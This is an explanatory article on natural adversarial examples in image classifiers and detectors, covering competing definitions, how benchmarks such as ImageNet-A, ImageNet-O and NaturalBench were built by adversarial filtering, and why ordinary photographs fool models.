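# Naturally occurring adversarial inputs in image benchmarks and deployed perception systems

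## What is a naturally occurring adversarial input?

A naturally occurring adversarial input, or natural adversarial example, is an unmodified photograph or real scene that people recognise easily but a computer-vision model gets wrong. One example, published in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), is a photograph of a dragonfly near a yellow shovel. An image classifier labelled the photograph "banana" with high confidence. The researchers suspected that the shovel caused the error, and when they changed the colours in the photograph, the classifier labelled it correctly.

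The subject falls between two older ones, the security of machine-learning systems against deliberate attack and their accuracy on everyday data. Researchers in the two fields use the word "adversarial" differently.

### Classifiers, confidence and ImageNet

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The scores usually add up to 100%, as in "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", an example from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). The class with the highest score is the prediction, and its score is the model's confidence. Ideally, a classifier would be right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, but the way the scores are calculated doesn't guarantee this. Another photograph from Hendrycks and colleagues shows a candle. ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images, labelled it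 a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images on which the highest-scoring class matches the answer key. The best-known test is ImageNet. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe its yearly competition, which began in 2010, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The classification task has 1,000 classes, some of them obscure. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that people are not very good at recognizing one of them, the dhole, an Asian wild dog. Top-1 accuracy penalizes a program for naming an object that is in the picture but missing from the answer key. The competition let entrants submit five labels per image to avoid this penalty, according to *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018).

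Classification gives one answer for a whole image, while detection requires a program to find every object and mark where it is. The ImageNet competition had a separate detection task with 200 categories. A detector can miss an object altogether, which is an error a classifier cannot make. Driving software depends on detection because it has to know where pedestrians are, so ImageNet classification results are only indirect evidence of how well it will work on the road.

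### What makes an input adversarial

The word "adversarial" comes from inputs that somebody built to fool a model. The standard demonstration starts with a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels correctly. The attacker works out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or slightly darker would make the model's answer worse, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in its harmful direction. The new image is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where x is the original image, y the correct label, L a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and ε the size of the shift. It still looks like a panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Such images can still fool a model after being printed on paper and photographed with a phone, according to the OpenAI post, and images made against one model very often fool another, which is called transfer. The weakness remains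 a concern, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) treats it as a security risk for models that take in both pictures and text.

The field has no agreed definition of "adversarial example", according to Goodfellow, who coined the term. He rejects the idea that the input must contain a tiny, invisible change. He prefers the definition that he and five co-authors gave in the OpenAI post, which covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". He counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading model tagged only as "material", because he deliberately looked for a context that would fool the model. The photograph is a less clear case than the dragonfly, because his family could tell that the object was fruit and their top guess was apple, but they weren't sure. *Adversarial Examples that Fool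 both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) adds another argument against requiring invisibility: if the change had to be imperceptible, no image could ever be adversarial for a human viewer.

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, kept the invisible change and turned it round. They worked with networks that answer yes-or-no questions about faces, 40 questions in all, such as whether the person is young or wears lipstick. An ordinary attack takes a right answer and looks for an imperceptible change that spoils it. They took wrong answers and looked for an imperceptible change that would repair them. Where one exists, they call the original photograph a natural adversarial image. Formally, an image x′ with correct label y qualifies for a classifier f if

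f(x′) ≠ y, f(x′ + η′) = y and S(x′ + η′, x′) ≥ τ

for some change η′. Here S is a similarity score meant to follow human perception, and the threshold τ is 0.95. (The 2016 paper prints the last inequality the wrong way round; Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, put it right.)

By this test, most of the networks' mistakes involve natural adversarial images. In the experiment, the networks answered 40 yes-or-no questions about each of 1,000 training photographs and got 3,790 of the 40,000 answers wrong. An imperceptible change to the image corrected 2,753 of those errors, just under 73%. For a second network, which answers all 40 questions at once, such changes corrected about 95% of errors. The same method made right answers wrong less often, in 37% of cases for the first set of networks and 44% for the second network. So the wrong answers mostly lay close to the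 boundary between yes and no, and closer than the right ones did. More than half of the errors that could be corrected this way early in training were still there, and still correctable, at the end.

That finding concerns where a network's decision boundaries lie. It is little evidence of whether a person would find the photograph easy, and some of the attributes ("attractive", "big nose") hardly have a right answer. The result may also depend partly on the yes-or-no format, in which any change to a wrong answer corrects it. With 1,000 classes, changing a wrong answer of "banana" could produce any of 998 other wrong labels.

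Hendrycks and colleagues define natural adversarial examples differently, as real, unmodified photographs that make a classifier's accuracy collapse. They collected 7,500 of them in a test set called ImageNet-A by keeping pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. They present this as an extension of Goodfellow's definition, because an attacker who can submit any image can pick one that the model already fails on instead of designing one. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, still uses ImageNet-A as its set of natural adversarial examples and puts human accuracy on it at about 90%. People therefore also get roughly one image in ten wrong, so "easily recognised" describes the set as a whole but not every picture in it.

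The three definitions give different answers for the dragonfly photo. For Hendrycks and colleagues it qualifies, since it is unmodified and they selected it for the error. Under the OpenAI definition it did not qualify when somebody took it, presumably with no classifier in mind, but it becomes adversarial once someone submits it to break a model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept this consequence in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where an input counts because an adversary supplied it and need not be special in any way. Under the test of Rozsa and colleagues the case is open. Changing the colour did correct the label, but a change that a viewer can see would not count, and someone would have to search for an invisible one.

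Some papers also use "natural" to mean natural-looking. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the phrase for generated inputs, such as handwritten digits with plausibly altered strokes. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, use it for photographs changed by an AI image editor. A language model proposes a new background, different weather or another surface colour, the editor makes the change, and the target classifier's scores guide the next attempt, up to 100 tries per picture. The resulting images are crafted adversarial examples, even if they look ordinary, because a search against the model produced them.

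### Neighbouring kinds of failure

Synthetic corruption starts from a clean picture and degrades it by a rule, such as adding random noise. The ImageNet-C benchmark applies 75 such rules. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) writes the general case as x′ = G(x, δ), where δ is a setting that controls how far to vary the image x. A natural adversarial example has no clean original and no such setting. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since some ImageNet-A photographs are foggy or out of focus, and Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that crafted examples and errors on noisy images are two forms of one phenomenon. The remedies can differ, however. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training a network on pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which helps greatly against synthetic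 corruption, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 of a percentage point.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It describes collections of images, not single photographs. Goodfellow gives the example that benchmark pictures tend to be clean and well framed, whereas people with phones take odd ones. A model can fail on a picture from the same source as its training data, and it can do well on pictures from a new source. ImageNet-A combines distribution shift with failures on individual images, because its photographs are a new collection and were also filtered to keep those that models got wrong.

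A label error is a fault in the benchmark's answer key. ImageNet has a class for shovels, so if the classifier had answered "shovel" to the dragonfly photograph, top-1 scoring would have marked it wrong even though the picture contains one. Its actual answer, "banana", is wrong on any reading of the picture. A failure like the "shovel" case reflects a flaw in the test, so anyone who counts failures has to exclude such cases before drawing conclusions about the model.

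Researchers dispute the boundary between naturally occurring adversarial inputs and ordinary test error, the mistakes that any imperfect model makes on a standard test. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) exclude natural images by defining an adversarial example as an input that would not occur naturally in the task. They argue first that the field has always called mistakes on natural images testing errors and treated them as a sign of poor generalisation. This is a fair point, but it is about vocabulary. They also argue that finding such images by brute force is laborious, because people would have to collect and label all the pictures. That objection is weaker now, since Hendrycks and colleagues could draw on millions of photographs that users of public websites had already labelled.

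At the other extreme, *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines natural adversarial examples as the set {x ∈ S | O(x) ≠ F(x)}, where S is all realistic natural images, O(x) is the true label and F(x) is the prediction. Under this definition, every mistake on a natural photograph counts, so natural adversarial examples are no different from ordinary test errors.

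Gilmer and colleagues explain why it is hard to distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary errors. They describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and just hopes that the model will get the next ordinary image wrong. Any model with a test error above zero is vulnerable. They found something close to this attack among users of a phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog. The users posted pictures that had fooled the app, of things like a granola bar and a traffic cone. Nothing in the pixels distinguishes such a picture from a test error.

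Human performance can still separate natural adversarial examples from other test errors. Some test errors fall on images that people would also get wrong, such as the dhole, and others fall on images that people find easy, such as a plain dragonfly. Natural adversarial examples are then the errors on easy images. This makes the category a matter of degree, since how easy an image is depends on who is looking and for how long. But it does pick out the mistakes that are surprising by comparison with human vision. Whether it also matters that someone is searching for these mistakes is a separate question about risk.

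### Existence, difficulty and prevalence

Much confusion about these images comes from running together three questions that need different evidence.

One photograph is enough to show that a classifier has natural adversarial examples, as the dragonfly does for the classifier that labelled it a banana. Showing that they exist is a weak claim, since even a very accurate model can have them. Gilmer and colleagues cite work on an artificial dataset where an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model's test error was below one in a hundred million.

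Difficulty is a model's error rate on a particular set of such images. DenseNet-121, which was not used to filter the images, has around 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, roughly 90 percentage points lower than on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This is good evidence that the difficulty transfers between models. A low score from the model used for filtering tells us almost nothing, because the images were selected for its errors. Goodfellow recognized this problem in 2018, when he insisted that an adversarial example need not succeed in fooling a model. If only successes counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

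Prevalence is the share of inputs, in a stated population, on which a model fails. If D is that population and A a set of images chosen from it, then

difficulty = Pr(f(x) ≠ y | x ∈ A), and prevalence = Pr(f(x) ≠ y | x ∈ D).

The first can be near 1 while the second takes almost any value, because A may be a large part of D or a tiny one. The choice of denominator also matters in the face experiment, where the 2,753 repairable errors are 73% of the networks' mistakes but only about 7% of their answers. A reader who mistook 73% for a failure rate would be off by a factor of ten.

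Which model to deploy depends on how common adversarial inputs are. Goodfellow compares an undefended ImageNet classifier with one trained to withstand crafted changes, which does better under attack but worse on clean images. The second classifier is the better choice only if at least about 7.1% of inputs are adversarial. His example concerns crafted inputs, but the same calculation applies to any model that gains accuracy on hard photographs and loses it on easy ones, and it requires knowing how often the hard ones occur.

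## How are sets of natural images that fool models collected?

Researchers collect these sets by adversarial filtering. They gather a large number of photographs, run a filter model on them, keep the ones it gets wrong and check those by hand. Language researchers were already using the technique when Hendrycks and colleagues brought it to image collection with ImageNet-A and a companion set, ImageNet-O.

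The researchers discarded every picture that a model classified correctly, partly to remove those it could solve by a simple cue. Basart (2021), a co-author of the original paper, explains in the dissertation *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that cows in photographs tend to stand on green pasture, so a classifier can score well on "cow" by recognising grass. Such spurious cues inflate accuracy on the standard test. Hendrycks and colleagues give a second aim of measuring worst-case performance on unaltered photographs. Neither aim requires the pictures to be typical, and the researchers were not trying to estimate how often classifiers fail.

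However, filtering out the pictures a model gets right does not reveal why it got them right. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) concede in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that a related method, which removes examples with spurious cues, may also remove examples that are genuinely easy. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore shows that a model does badly on the pictures left after removing those ResNet-50 classified correctly. It is weaker evidence that the model had been relying on cues such as grass.

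### The rules behind ImageNet-A

The researchers began by cutting ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200, chosen so that any confusion among them would be an egregious error. A program that takes a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier has made a mistake that many people would make, whereas one that takes a Persian cat for a candle has gone badly wrong. They also dropped

- rare classes, such as "snow leopard";
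- classes whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as "iPod";
- vague classes, such as "spiral";
- classes that usually form the background of a picture, such as "valley";
- classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house", which could easily appear in one photograph.

The remaining 200 still span most of ImageNet's broad categories. A random guess among them would be right 0.5% of the time.

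The candidate images came mainly from iNaturalist, a website where users post and label millions of pictures of animals and plants, and from Flickr, where users tag photographs of objects. More came from the search engine DuckDuckGo. The pool had to be large because the filter removes so many images. If the pool had contained only the original ImageNet test images, some classes would have had no pictures left after the first round.

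Two versions of ResNet-50, which the researchers chose because it was so widely used, then served as filter models. Both had learned from the ordinary ImageNet training set. One had extra training on the 200 classes alone, and the other kept its original training but could answer only with those 200. Each network looked at ten crops of every photograph, meaning ten partly overlapping cut-outs. If x is a photograph with correct label y, cⱼ(x) is its j-th crop, and fₖ and pₖ are the prediction and confidence of network k, the photograph stayed in the pool only if

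fₖ(cⱼ(x)) ≠ y for all ten crops, and pₖ(y | x) ≤ 0.15, for both networks.

One correct answer on one crop was enough to remove a picture. This is much stricter than keeping every picture that a model gets wrong on a single crop, since a classifier can miss an object just because it sits at the edge of the frame. The 15% limit on confidence in the correct class removes near misses, such as a dragonfly picture to which a network gives 45% "banana" and 40% "dragonfly". The researchers wanted errors like those that crafted attacks produce, where the model gives the correct class little weight.

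Some mistakes recurred often in the remaining images, especially confusions between Persian cats and lynxes. To get a wide variety of errors, the researchers let each type of confusion appear at most 15 times in the shortlist. Because this cap reduced the differences in frequency, nobody can use ImageNet-A to learn which mistakes are most common.

Graduate students made the final selection by hand, which took several months. They kept pictures that showed a recognisable example of the right class and of no other class on the list. Basart explains that many pictures in the ImageNet test set contain objects from several classes, which makes the usual labelling methods unreliable for this job, so the students memorised the classes. They kept only 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The finished set has 7,500 images.

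Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, so the choice of classes does not explain their low scores on ImageNet-A. Filtering for pictures that models misclassify also keeps pictures that are blurred beyond recognition or carry the wrong label. Selecting from the filtered pictures by hand leaves ones that people recognize easily, though some label errors may remain.

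### ImageNet-O and objects outside the list

ImageNet-O contains 2,000 pictures of things that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as the photosphere (the visible surface of the sun) and verdigris (the green coating on old copper). A classifier limited to those classes can't label these pictures correctly, but it can report low confidence, which would let a larger system set the picture aside or pass it to a person. ImageNet-O includes only pictures for which ResNet-50 instead reported high confidence in one of the 1,000 classes.

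The researchers started with ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes, and removed the familiar 1,000. They kept the pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence, then selected good ones by hand. Earlier tests had used random noise, coloured blobs, close-ups of textures or pictures from scene datasets as unfamiliar inputs. A model can detect some of these from small-scale pixel statistics without recognising any objects. The researchers chose ImageNet-22K to address this problem, because it was gathered in the same way as ImageNet and its pictures differ mainly in what they show. They advise against testing any model trained on ImageNet-22K, since its training data would have included the classes meant to be unfamiliar.

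Basart also acknowledges the possible objection that a model trained with an extra "background" class might assign these pictures to that class. The researchers did not test such models because ImageNet has no background class.

Accuracy makes no sense as a measure when there is no right answer, so the test asks whether confidence separates the unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. The researchers mix the 2,000 pictures with ordinary ImageNet validation images from 200 known classes, 50 per class, which makes 10,000. Each picture gets an anomaly score equal to the negative of the classifier's highest confidence, so that the least confident predictions rank as the most suspicious. For any cut-off on this ranking,

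precision = unfamiliar pictures flagged / all pictures flagged, and

recall = unfamiliar pictures flagged / 2,000.

Suppose a cut-off flags 100 pictures and 20 of them are unfamiliar. Precision is then 20% and recall is 1%. Lowering the cut-off flags more pictures, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. The final score is the area under the curve of precision against recall for every cut-off, abbreviated AUPR. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 16.7% because 2,000 of the 12,000 pictures are unfamiliar, so precision would be about 16.7% at any cut-off. The lowest possible score is about 9%, which a classifier would get if it were more confident about every unfamiliar picture than about any familiar one.

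ResNet-50, the filter model, scored 16.2%, slightly worse than random. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the filtering, scored 16.1%.

### Why transfer was not a foregone conclusion

The central result of the original ImageNet-A study is that the images also fool models that were not used to filter them. DenseNet-121 classified 2.16% of the images correctly, and a newly trained ResNet-50 with the same design as the filter models classified 2.17% correctly. Basart counts a set as transferring when models that took no part in the filtering do about as badly as the filter model, and these two scores differ by only 0.01 percentage points. If the filter had mainly caught errors peculiar to the two networks it used, DenseNet-121 should have recovered much of its usual accuracy of around 90%.

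Earlier work gave reasons to expect a weaker result. Previous demonstrations that misclassified images transfer between models had used artificially distorted pictures. Images that a generative program creates to fool one classifier often fail to fool another. Basart also points to language research, where AFLite, the most popular filtering algorithm, had apparently produced data that did not transfer to weaker models.

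AFLite starts from a numerical representation of each example, which the filter model computes. It trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data and has them predict the answers for the rest. Each example i then receives a predictability score,

p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i,

counting only predictions by classifiers that had not trained on i. The algorithm throws out the most predictable examples and repeats the process, until the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size or too few examples score above a threshold.

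The evidence for poor transfer comes from *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), a test of everyday physical knowledge. Each question gives a goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle, and two possible methods. Bisk and colleagues filtered the questions using BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. BERT then scored 66.8%, while GPT, which has 124 million parameters and did worse than BERT on most other tests, scored 69.2%. The filter had therefore lowered BERT's score more than GPT's.

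This is a small gap on one dataset, and other language results show the opposite. Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With RoBERTa as the filter model, RoBERTa's own accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Weaker models fell further, BERT from 91.3% to 57.0% and a still weaker model from 88.7% to 51.9%. The models were also trained on the filtered data, but the smaller training set explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa still reached 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the examples the filter kept were hard for people as well. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports a similar pattern across four language tasks, where every other model scored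 lower as the filter model got stronger. On one of these tasks, most models normally score 80–90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with a strong model.

Basart's contrast between images and language therefore looks too sharp. A better-supported difference is that AFLite removes the easiest examples and keeps a sizeable remainder, whereas the ImageNet-A procedure keeps only the hardest. Le Bras and colleagues also ran AFLite on ImageNet and stopped when 40% of the data was left. The accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the filter model in that experiment, fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, and ResNet-50's fell from 79.2% to 50.1%. These drops are large, but both accuracies remained far above 2%.

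The images in the original study also did not fully transfer to every network. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of the filter models, scored 6%, but DeiT-base, a newer network with a different design, scored 28%, which was too high to meet Basart's standard of doing about as badly as the filter model. All these networks were trained on the same ImageNet pictures, which may be one source of their shared mistakes.

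### From whole images to single objects

In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. They filtered images with EfficientDet-D7, a detector trained on MSCOCO, a standard dataset with 80 categories of common objects. The candidates were the roughly 1.9 million pictures in the OpenImages training set, whose boxes cover 600 categories.

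Detection needs a rule for deciding when a predicted box and a correct box refer to the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Lau and colleagues looked for two kinds of error, both at a confidence above 0.8. In one, the predicted box did not overlap any correct box by more than 0.5. In the other, it did, but the detector gave the object the wrong label. They did not collect cases where the detector missed an object altogether, such as a pedestrian, because such misses are common in crowded scenes.

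This search turned up 43,860 pictures, a little over 2% of the pool. Many were false alarms because OpenImages does not mark every object in every picture, so a detector that correctly finds an unmarked horse appears to be wrong. Five annotators therefore voted on whether the stated class was right in each case, and the majority decided. They also checked that the box fitted and that the object was not blurred, partly hidden, or a drawing or billboard image. 18.1% of the pictures passed these checks, leaving 7,934 pictures with 9,943 objects. Other annotators then marked every object from the 80 MSCOCO categories in these pictures, and reviewers corrected their work.

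The standard score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). Like the AUPR, it summarises the precision-recall curve, but it does so for each category and averages the results. Lau and colleagues report that EfficientDet-D7's mAP fell from 53.4 on MSCOCO to 13.6 on the new set, a relative drop of 74.5%.

| Detector | MSCOCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Same, ignoring detections of objects outside the 80 categories |
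|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 (filter model) | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| RetinaNet-R50 | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Mask RCNN R50 | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| Faster RCNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

The errors transferred to other models. RetinaNet scored lower than the filter model, and the best of the five models scored less than two points above the filter model. Faster RCNN lost only 36.3% of its score because it started with a lower one, and it ended up level with EfficientDet-D7.

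The last column shows the results when Lau and colleagues stopped counting detections of objects outside the 80 categories as errors. The set contains many such objects, including a shark that the detector labels an airplane and a moth that it labels an umbrella. These failures resemble those in ImageNet-O, because the detector has no category for sharks and the error is its high confidence. Without these errors, EfficientDet-D7 lost about half its MSCOCO score instead of three quarters, and Faster RCNN lost nothing. Much of the original drop therefore comes from unfamiliar objects, although the better detectors also do far worse on familiar ones.

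### From labels to questions

Later models take in a picture together with a question about it, so *NaturalBench* (2024) defines a natural adversarial sample as a picture paired with a question that people can answer easily but a model cannot. *NaturalBench* started with Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and looked for pairs of photographs that two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, mixed up. These models score how well a caption fits a picture, and a pair counted as a mix-up if, for instance, a photograph scored higher with the other photograph's caption than with its own. This search produced about 2,000 pairs of similar-looking scenes. Annotators removed about 800 pairs in which one caption fitted both pictures.

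ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions whose answers differ between the photographs, for example "yes" for one and "no" for the other. Two annotators answered each question while looking at the picture, and a question was kept only if both agreed on the correct answer. The first release had 10,000 samples, including some with pictures from other collections.

Each test item pairs two photographs with two questions, so a model that ignores the pictures and always answers "yes" gains no advantage. Under the strictest scoring, a model must answer both questions correctly for both photographs. People scored above 90%, and GPT-4o, among the best models at the time, trailed them by more than 50 percentage points. This scoring rule magnifies such gaps, because a model that got each of the four answers right 80% of the time, independently, would get all four right only about 41% of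 the time.

ImageNet-A was built from images that ResNet-50 had mislabelled, and was then used to test other classifiers. *NaturalBench* used caption-matching errors to find confusable scenes, but did not choose questions according to whether any question-answering model got them wrong. Selection therefore did not directly produce the low scores on NaturalBench, whereas it did for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. The search for confusable pairs still makes NaturalBench harder than a random sample of photographs would be.

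## Why do ordinary photographs fool image classifiers?

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed several causes for the errors that different networks share. Classifiers seemed to associate a class with things that often appear near it, such as nails with wood, shovels with snow, and hummingbirds with hummingbird feeders. They seemed to rely too heavily on colour and texture, as in some of the dragonfly photographs. They also seemed to apply some classes too broadly, labelling bicycles and even circles as tricycles, and thin radiating lines as harvestmen, which are long-legged relatives of spiders.

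These are impressions from looking at failures, most of which have more than one possible explanation. A classifier may label a snowy scene "shovel" because of the snow or because of a shovel-like shape in it. Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate such explanations.

### Background objects

Hummingbird feeders are the best-tested example. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports that a feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. No other class in the training set shows these feeders, so a network can treat the feeder as part of the bird without making more errors in training. The researchers collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and found some that four classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Two of these show bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still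 chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

A search for similar cases covered all 1,000 classes. The method splits a network's evidence for a class into components, and a person then marks the components that respond mainly to something other than the object. The search found 322 such features in 233 classes, including graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

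For 100 of these features, the researchers built a test set of photographs that show the feature without the object. The set can be used to compare networks but not to estimate how often such errors occur, because they kept only photographs on which at least two of the four classifiers failed. The score measures how well a network's confidence in, say, "hummingbird" separates photographs of hummingbirds from photographs of bare feeders, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ConvNeXt-L, a modern network, scored 0.803 after training on ImageNet alone and 0.910 after first training on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with a separate class for bird feeders. The researchers also took another ResNet-50 and subtracted the marked components' contribution from its class scores, which raised its result from 0.630 to 0.763 without retraining. Both results support the view that learned associations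 cause these errors, though neither change eliminated them.

ImageNet networks rely more on the main object than on the background. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) blanked out the main object in ordinary ImageNet photographs, and ResNet-50 then named the right class only 6.2% of the time. When they blanked out the background instead, ResNet-50 was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for whole pictures.

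### Texture and over-broad concepts

The idea that these networks rely on texture comes largely from an experiment by Robert Geirhos and co-workers. They made hybrid pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture filled the background as well as the object and included bits of outline. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

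Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. When they smoothed away fine texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which preserves texture but breaks up the parts of an object, the network kept only 28%. People who saw the shuffled pictures for a fifth of a second kept 76%. A newer training recipe raised ResNet-50's figure on the shuffled pictures to 62%, so the weakness is not built into the network's design.

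The title of their paper is slightly too strong. By their own measurements, this kind of smoothing removes only about half of the texture, and most of the test pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. But the result fits the ImageNet-A findings, where training on pictures with artificial textures barely helped, so texture is probably not the main cause of errors there. Colour can cause an individual error, as it did for the dragonfly next to the shovel, but one recoloured photograph doesn't show how often this happens.

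The evidence for over-broad concepts is thinner. *NatADiff* (2025) includes heat maps for three ImageNet-A photographs, showing which parts of each most affect ResNet-50's score for the wrong class. For a school bus labelled "snowplow", the map highlights the bus and the snowbanks along the road. For a snail labelled "cockroach", it highlights the snail and its shadow, and for a power switch labelled "pay phone", the switch itself. The network may have learned rules like "vehicle beside snowbanks", "dark oval" and "upright box", but three maps cannot confirm this. Confirming it would take further tests, such as classifying a photograph of the same bus without the snow.

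### Losing the object in the scene

In those three pictures the evidence for the wrong label lay at least partly on the object, but in a larger sample it seemed to lie mostly elsewhere. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) observed that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than in ImageNet, with more clutter around them and in odder places, such as stingrays lying on a shore. They drew 100 of the photographs at random and used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that count towards a chosen label. The classifier, a ResNeXt-50, got 6 of the 100 right. In about 70% of its errors, the region highlighted for the wrong label did not overlap the object. It labelled one stingray "volcano" with 88% confidence, mostly because of the surroundings. When the researchers mapped the correct label instead, the highlighted region was often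 on the object.

They judged the overlap by eye, and a map cannot show what the network would have predicted without the background, so they also tried directing networks to the object. They built classifiers into Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to hold an object and then labels each one, and used the most confident label as the prediction. Separately, ten volunteers cropped the pictures by hand. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-A in percent. "Enlarged" means 800×600 pixels, the size the detectors used.

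| Network | Whole picture | Whole picture, enlarged | Inside a detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (same design as the filter models) | 0.0 | 3.9 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 22.3 | 34.8 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 38.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1 | – | 45.7 | 49.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp training | 44.7 | – | 54.0 | 59.6 |

At equal resolution, detection tripled the accuracy of ResNeXt-101, from 7.43% to 22.31%. Some of this gain may come from extra training, because the detector had learned from pictures with marked objects from only the 200 relevant classes. This is less of a concern for EfficientNet-B7. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to retrain that network, so they gave it 20 regions per picture proposed by another detector, and its accuracy still rose by more than seven percentage points.

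Cropping by hand helped more, but it both removes the background and enlarges the object, because the software stretches every crop to the network's input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on crops that kept the object at roughly its original size. Accuracy rose from 0% to 16.94%, and enlarging the crops brought it to 25.17%, so removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Accuracy started at zero because of how the images were filtered, so almost any change to them could only have raised it. That effect is probably small, though, since a freshly trained ResNet-50 gets only about 2% on the originals.

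The results also vary with the size of the object. In 2,140 of the 7,373 cropped pictures, the object spanned more than half the width or height of the frame, and ResNet-50's accuracy after cropping at the original size was only 11.9%. These pictures had little background to remove, so most of the errors must have another cause. In 868 pictures, the object spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the frame. Accuracy on these was 7.6% at the original size and 27.5% at double the size, so many of the objects were too small for the network.

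Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, offers a mechanism for the effect of background. Many classifiers end by dividing the picture into a grid of N cells, computing a list of features hᵢ for each cell, averaging the features and turning the average into class scores z. Because the last step is linear, this is the same as scoring every cell separately and averaging the scores:

z = (1/N) Σᵢ (Θᵀhᵢ + b),

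where Θ and b are the weights of the final layer. Suppose a dragonfly fills 5 cells out of 100, each of which gives "dragonfly" a score of 10, while the other 95 cells give "dragonfly" 0 and "banana" 1. The averages are 0.5 for "dragonfly" and 0.95 for "banana", so the picture comes out as a banana even though the network recognised the insect where it was.

Karjauv examined the predictions of the separate cells in five networks. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 (trained differently from the version in the table) classified 7.2% of whole pictures correctly, but at least one cell ranked the correct class first in 38.9% of the pictures. For MaxViT, a newer design, the figures were 23.3% and 56.9%. So in many pictures the network has some evidence for the right answer, but averaging the cells hides it. The number of such pictures is hard to estimate, because one correct cell is enough for a picture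 to count, and having more cells makes it more likely that one is right by luck.

### What zooming can and cannot show

The same difficulty affects a much-cited result from Taesiri and colleagues. They resized each picture to 36 scales, from 10 to 1,024 pixels on the shorter side, and took a 224×224 crop at each of 9 positions, which gave 324 versions of every picture. Enlarging the ImageNet-A pictures and cropping to the centre was enough to raise ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Given a set of 36 of the crops, the network classified at least one correctly for 55.68% of the pictures. Random guessing would give about 18%, since each of the 36 guesses has a 1 in 200 chance of being right.

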